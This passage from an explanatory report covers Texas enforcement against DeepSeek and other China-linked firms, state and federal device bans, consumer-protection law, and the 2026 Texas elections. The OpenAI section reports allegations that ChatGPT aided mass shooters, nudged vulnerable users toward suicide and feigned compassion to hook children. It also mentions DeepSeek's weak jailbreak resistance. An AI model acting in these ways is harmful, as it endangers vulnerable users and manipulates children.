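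Pitman contrasted the Texas rule with Montana's attempt to ban TikTok for everyone in the state, which another federal judge had blocked less than two weeks earlier. If Texas barred private citizens from using DeepSeek, it would face the same objection. The device ban is easier to defend because it leaves private use alone, but that also means it doesn't protect a Texan who types her medical history into the app at home. To protect her, the state has to prove a violation of a law such as the TDPSA. The TDPSA doesn't cover a state employee who uploads a draft budget, but the device ban does.

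### Other states and Congress

The Hill reported that Virginia and New York had issued similar bans by mid-February 2025. The Pentagon, NASA and the Navy had also told their employees not to use DeepSeek, according to the National Law Review's *Texas AG Investigates DeepSeek + List of Banned Countries Expands* (2025).

In a memo to his staff, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen (2025), banned DeepSeek for any governmental purpose and, going further than Paxton, said that outside parties that want to do business with his department may not use it either. Read literally, that would stop a contractor from using DeepSeek even for unrelated clients, whereas the Texas rule restricts contractors only on state devices and on personal devices they use for state work. Knudsen's staff can ask for a waiver if they need DeepSeek for an investigation.

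On 6 March 2025 Knudsen and 20 other attorneys general, including Paxton, asked Congress to pass the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (H.R. 1121), which a Republican and a Democrat had proposed in the House. Their letter, the Montana Department of Justice's *Support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), cited Congress's 2022 ban on TikTok on federal devices as a precedent. The attorneys general also expected the Trump administration to ban DeepSeek on its own authority if it had not already done so. Virginia's attorney general signed the letter, but New York's did not.

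Much of the letter to Congress concerns other Chinese spying, such as the hacking of the US Treasury and the 2023 spy balloon, rather than DeepSeek. The attorneys general's main evidence about the chatbot was an ABC News report that hidden code could send users' data to the Chinese government. This appears to be the China Mobile code that Feroot found, though Feroot did not see it send any data.

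The day before, another signer, Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti, had said in his office's *TN AG Warns Consumers* (2025) that the state had banned DeepSeek on its own phones and computers. He advised private citizens to make sure they understood the risks to their privacy and security before using it.

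## Later Texas cases against companies linked to China

By mid-June 2025, Paxton had sent TP-Link, Alibaba, CapCut and several other companies the same kind of notice he had sent DeepSeek. He told them they were violating the TDPSA and gave them 30 days to comply. TP-Link makes internet routers, Alibaba runs online marketplaces and develops AI models, and CapCut is a video-editing app from ByteDance. His office presented the notices as a follow-up to the DeepSeek investigation.

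This time the office specified the duties, saying that companies must disclose whether they process consumers' data, let people opt out of data collection, and delete data on request. The second duty is overstated, because the act gives Texans no general right to opt out of collection. The office did not say which duties each company had failed to meet. Paxton said he wanted to keep Texans' data from "falling into the hands of the CCP," though none of the three duties would guarantee that.

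The case against TP-Link went furthest. In October 2025 Paxton opened an investigation into whether the company had misled customers about its independence from China, whether its products had worse security flaws than comparable American ones, and whether its devices broke Texas privacy law, according to Insurance Journal's *Texas AG Threatens Action Against Chinese Company for Potential Privacy Violations* (2025). He sued four months later under the DTPA.

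### Five suits in four days

Paxton sued TP-Link Systems on Tuesday, 17 February 2026, and promised more suits that week against "CCP-aligned companies." By Friday he had also sued the drone company Anzu Robotics, the security camera company Lorex, and the online retailers Temu and Shein. Alibaba and CapCut were not among the five.

TP-Link had split in 2024 into TP-Link Systems, a California company that took over the business outside China, and a separate company that kept the Chinese business. According to Courthouse News' *Texas AG sues Wi-Fi company over links to China*, Paxton says the California company then labeled its routers "Made in Vietnam," although nearly all the components come from China and Vietnamese workers only assemble them. He also says it advertised the routers as private and secure, although Chinese state-sponsored hackers had exploited flaws in their software, and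 failed to tell customers that Chinese law obliges it to share data from its apps with the Chinese government.

Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from TP-Link, or up to $250,000 if the victim is 65 or older, Bloomberg Government reported. The state also wants a court to order TP-Link to label its devices "Made in China," stop telling Texans the devices are secure, and stop collecting data without informed consent.

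TP-Link replied that the claims "are without merit and will be proven false." It said that it is an independent American company, that the Chinese government has no ownership or control over it, and that its chief executive lives in California and has never belonged to the CCP. It stores American users' networking data on Amazon's cloud servers.

TP-Link's statement answers the data claim better than the labeling claim, because it did not address where the components come from. According to Engadget's *Texas AG sues TP-Link over purported connection to China* (2026), Paxton argues that TP-Link must obey Chinese data laws because its ownership and supply chain are tied to China. Where a company buys its parts is weak evidence for that conclusion. The hacking supports the charge of false advertising much better than the suggestion that TP-Link works for Beijing, since attackers can exploit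 a badly secured router without any help from its maker. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments by early December 2026.

The Temu suit, against its parent company PDD Holdings and an affiliate called WhaleCo, focuses more on what an app does on a customer's phone. Paxton called Temu "spyware disguised as a shopping app" and said it has functions that access the phone's storage and location data. He brought four DTPA claims and asked for an injunction and potentially more than $1 million, according to KSAT's *Texas sues online retailer Temu, known for dramatic discounts and privacy concerns* (2026). The penalties per violation are the same as in the TP-Link case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas AG Paxton Files Data Harvesting Suit Against PDD, WhaleCo* (2026).

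PDD has its headquarters in Ireland but is tied to the Chinese retailer Pinduoduo. Paxton cited the same Chinese intelligence law that critics of DeepSeek worry about. He also alleged that Temu loses $30 on each order because its real business is collecting data. Even if the figure is right, the loss is weak evidence of that, since a company might also sell at a loss to win customers from Amazon.

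Paxton also alleges, in a claim unrelated to China, that Temu advertises steep discounts when the "sale" price is just the regular price. Consumer protection lawyers have brought cases like this for decades, and Texas could win penalties on this claim even if a jury rejected the spying allegations. Temu had not answered KSAT's request for comment when the story appeared. When Arkansas brought a similar suit in 2024, Temu called the allegations unfounded and blamed a short seller, an investor who profits if a company's shares fall. The Texas case does not appear to have produced a ruling or settlement.

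Paxton's other three suits combined security and consumer complaints. He accused Austin-based Anzu of being a "passthrough" for the blacklisted Chinese drone maker DJI, CyberInsider reported. Lorex allegedly sold its cameras as "safe, private, and secure" while hiding that they contained parts from a firm the US government has designated a Chinese military company. Shein, founded in China but now based in Singapore, is accused of selling toxic products and exposing customers' data to the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Shein Challenged by Texas Over Product and Data Safety Concerns* (2026).

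Abbott had added TP-Link and Shein to the prohibited technologies list a few weeks earlier, and Paxton mentioned this in his petition against TP-Link. The listing adds little as evidence, but it can hurt a company in court or in the market. King & Spalding now advises businesses to monitor the list because a relationship with a listed company raises the risk of a suit.

### Why the state prefers the deception law

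No general Texas law forbids a company from being exposed to Chinese intelligence demands. To sue over that exposure under the DTPA, the attorney general argues that the company deceived its customers. He can say that the Chinese connection makes a statement such as "secure" or "Made in Vietnam" false or, if the company made no such statement, that it knowingly kept quiet about the connection to get people to buy. Because the violation is the deception, the state does not have to prove that any Chinese agency obtained any data.

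The standard of proof also helps the state. Texas courts treat a statement as deceptive if it could mislead "an ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person," and the attorney general need not show that it misled or harmed anyone. Bracewell and Syed (2026) write in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that Texas also claims the power to pursue statements that no consumer relied on. In its suit against the gaming platform Roblox, the state cited a blog post from 2009. Bracewell and Syed's law firm represented Google against Texas, so they have reason to dislike this reading, but their examples come from the state's filings.

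The DTPA also lacks the TDPSA's 30-day cure period, in which TP-Link could have corrected a faulty privacy notice and owed nothing. The attorney general must normally contact a company a week before suing under the DTPA, but the company cannot end the case by stopping the conduct. He can sue over what a company "has engaged in" as well as what it is doing now, so TP-Link could owe penalties for every misleading label since the split.

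Texas can obtain a court order quickly under the DTPA, as its suit against Hisense, a Chinese television maker, shows. Paxton sued Hisense and four other television makers in December 2025, alleging that their sets secretly recorded what people watched. Within days he obtained a temporary restraining order that barred Hisense from collecting Texans' viewing data or transferring it to anyone, according to Willkie (2025). The judge granted the order ex parte, without first hearing from the company. A similar order against DeepSeek would protect its users more than a better privacy notice would, at least if DeepSeek obeyed it.

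A deception case usually ends in more honest marketing. Even if Texas wins everything it wants from TP-Link, the company can still sell routers made largely of Chinese parts if it discloses them and gets customers' consent before collecting their data. That would help buyers who read the label and care about it, but it wouldn't fix flaws in the routers people already own.

Courts have also been less receptive than Paxton's announcements suggest. Judges refused restraining orders against two of the other television makers, Samsung and TCL, which is also Chinese. LG argued that Texas had identified no misstatement aimed specifically at Texans, and the state dropped that case after a hearing but before the judge ruled, keeping the right to refile. In January 2025 a state appeals court in Corpus Christi accepted a similar argument from Google. It found that Texas did not have jurisdiction on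 the basis of allegedly misleading statements that employees directed "from afar." DeepSeek, whose staff wrote one privacy policy in Hangzhou for users everywhere, would cite that ruling, and Texas would cite its later win against Yelp.

TikTok also argues that users of its free app are not consumers under the DTPA, which defines a consumer as someone who buys or leases goods or services, or tries to. This argument would matter even more to a free chatbot. In January 2026 an intermediate appeals court turned down TikTok's request to intervene, but as of February the Texas Supreme Court had not decided the question. Bracewell and Syed note that technology companies tend to settle before anyone litigates the penalties, so the court may not get many chances to decide it. Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion in 2024 and Google for $1.375 billion in 2025.

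Those settlements give the state a reason to continue. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Meta money goes to the state treasury, and quoted Joanna Forster, a lawyer for large technology companies, as saying of Paxton that "he's also been winning." DeepSeek has much less to lose in Texas than Meta and Google, which had large American businesses to protect.

A deception case against DeepSeek would probably have to rest on what the company failed to disclose, since it never hid where it stored data. Texas could argue, as it did in the TP-Link suit, that a company must warn customers that Chinese law may force it to hand over their data. A jury might find that persuasive. DeepSeek would answer that its privacy policy gives readers enough warning by saying that data is stored in the People's Republic of China.

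### The OpenAI suit and the Texas AI law

Paxton's most ambitious AI case is against an American company and does not depend on claims about a foreign government. On 23 October 2026 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County, where he had also sued TP-Link. He alleges that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as safe although it has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide, and hooked children by imitating compassion so that OpenAI could collect their data.

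Paxton wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence. He also wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models. He is trying to hold Altman personally liable, which Smalley called unusual. His announcement of the DeepSeek investigation contained no comparable demand. OpenAI said it works with experts to reduce risks and wants AI policies "that apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company."

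Klibanoff (2026) pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's Senate campaign, owns a competing chatbot, Grok. People had used Grok to make fake pornographic images, some based on photos of children. California was investigating, but Texas had taken no action against Musk. This is a fair reason to ask how Paxton chose his targets, though it doesn't make the claims against OpenAI false.

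The same kind of suit would be harder to bring against DeepSeek, even though its models did much worse than American ones when NIST tested them with jailbreaks. When a company boasts about safety, the state can try to disprove its claims, but DeepSeek's researchers had been open about R1's weaknesses. Under a deception law, that openness protects the company regardless of how the model behaves.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), signed in June 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, applies regardless of what a company advertises. It covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas or makes a product that Texans use, which almost certainly includes DeepSeek. But very little of what Paxton accused DeepSeek of would violate it. The act forbids building or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully, infringe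 constitutional rights, or produce child sexual abuse material. It has no rule against storing data in China or having ties to a foreign government.

TRAIGA's intent requirement would defeat most other claims. Weak protection against jailbreaks does not show that a developer wanted its model to help criminals, and the act shields developers when someone else misuses their systems. The state could argue that DeepSeek's censorship infringes users' constitutional rights, but it would have to prove that this was the company's sole intent and explain how a private company can violate a right that protects people from government. TRAIGA also gives companies 60 days to cure a violation, twice as long as the TDPSA. DeepSeek's conduct in early 2025 came before the act took effect.

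### Should a state police national security?

Paxton treats foreign access to data as a harm to consumers. In his view, people who buy a router have been cheated if they would have chosen another brand knowing that Chinese agencies might access their data. This is, within limits, a reasonable use of consumer law, because people care who can read their messages and can't find out for themselves where a router's parts come from or what Chinese law requires of its maker.

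In Bloomberg Law's *State Security Laws Complicate Compliance Efforts* (2026), David Kessler, Ian Richardson and Samuel Rebo of the law firm Paul Weiss cite the TP-Link suit as an example of states making their own national security policy. They warn that states do not always coordinate this extra regulation with federal authorities. The US Constitution leaves foreign affairs mainly to the federal government, and courts have struck down state measures that interfere. A federal judge blocked Montana's TikTok ban in 2023 partly because the state was probably pursuing a foreign policy aim reserved for the federal government.

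Texas has a better defense than Montana had because it is enforcing a general consumer statute that it also uses against Samsung, Roblox and OpenAI, while Montana passed a law against one Chinese-owned app. Paxton weakened that defense by announcing a week of suits against "CCP-aligned companies" and calling one of the suits a warning to "any Chinese entity."

That February, the Trump administration paused plans to ban TP-Link's routers ahead of a meeting between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping, Engadget noted, citing Reuters. Anyone who thinks federal action is too slow can cite the pause as proof that states must act. But it may also have been a bargaining decision, and a state that sues the same company two weeks later could undercut it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the president was neglecting a danger or managing it.

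King & Spalding wrote that it was unclear how Texas's claims about country of origin would fit with the federal labeling rules that US Customs and Border Protection administers. If a router assembled in Vietnam counts as Vietnamese under those rules, TP-Link could be unable to comply with both the rules and a Texas order to label it "Made in China".

A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 limits American companies' ability to give buyers and suppliers linked to China access to large collections of sensitive personal data. TP-Link or Temu could argue that the federal government has already decided which transfers are too dangerous. But the rule's ban on data brokerage doesn't cover companies that collect data directly from the people it describes, as DeepSeek's app does with its users' chats, so Texas can fairly argue that there is still room for state action.

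In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. TRAIGA is a more obvious target than the DTPA, which dates from 1973 and does not mention AI.

Paxton sued TP-Link on the first day of early voting in the Republican primary for the US Senate, in which he was challenging the incumbent, John Cornyn. KSAT called the timing of the suits "notable." Paxton had been investigating TP-Link since October, and federal and Florida officials were also looking into it, so he did not invent the case for the campaign. The legal reason for filing five suits within four days is less clear.

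### The 2026 elections

Paxton won the nomination but lost the Senate race on 3 November 2026 to the Democrat James Talarico. Democrats won every statewide office that day, according to *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda* (Rahman, 2026). Nathan Johnson, a state senator and corporate litigator from Dallas, beat the Republican Mayes Middleton by more than five points and will take over as attorney general in January 2027.

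In an interview in The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026), Johnson listed consumer protection and antitrust enforcement among his most urgent priorities and said Paxton had neglected both. He used the words "bogus" and "political stunts" for other cases, including suits against a Muslim civil rights group and a Catholic charity for migrants. Paxton's office had dropped almost two dozen suits since the election, but those the interviewer named did not include any of the February suits against companies linked to China.

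During the campaign, Johnson also proposed an "AI audit" of the state's consumer protection, competition and employment laws to find where the legislature should update them to address harms from AI, according to Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026). He will need Republican votes to pass any updates, since Republicans still control the state senate, but he can settle, continue or drop the TP-Link and Temu cases without legislative approval.

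Control of the prohibited technologies list will pass to Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative from Austin. Radcliffe (2026) reported in *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* that she defeated Abbott with 56% of the vote in the election-night count. Under the state constitution, she should take office on 19 January 2027, a week after the legislature meets. She campaigned against leaders who, she said, cared more about ideological fights than everyday concerns. As governor, she could take DeepSeek off the list, but she would then have to explain why state employees should trust it with their work.
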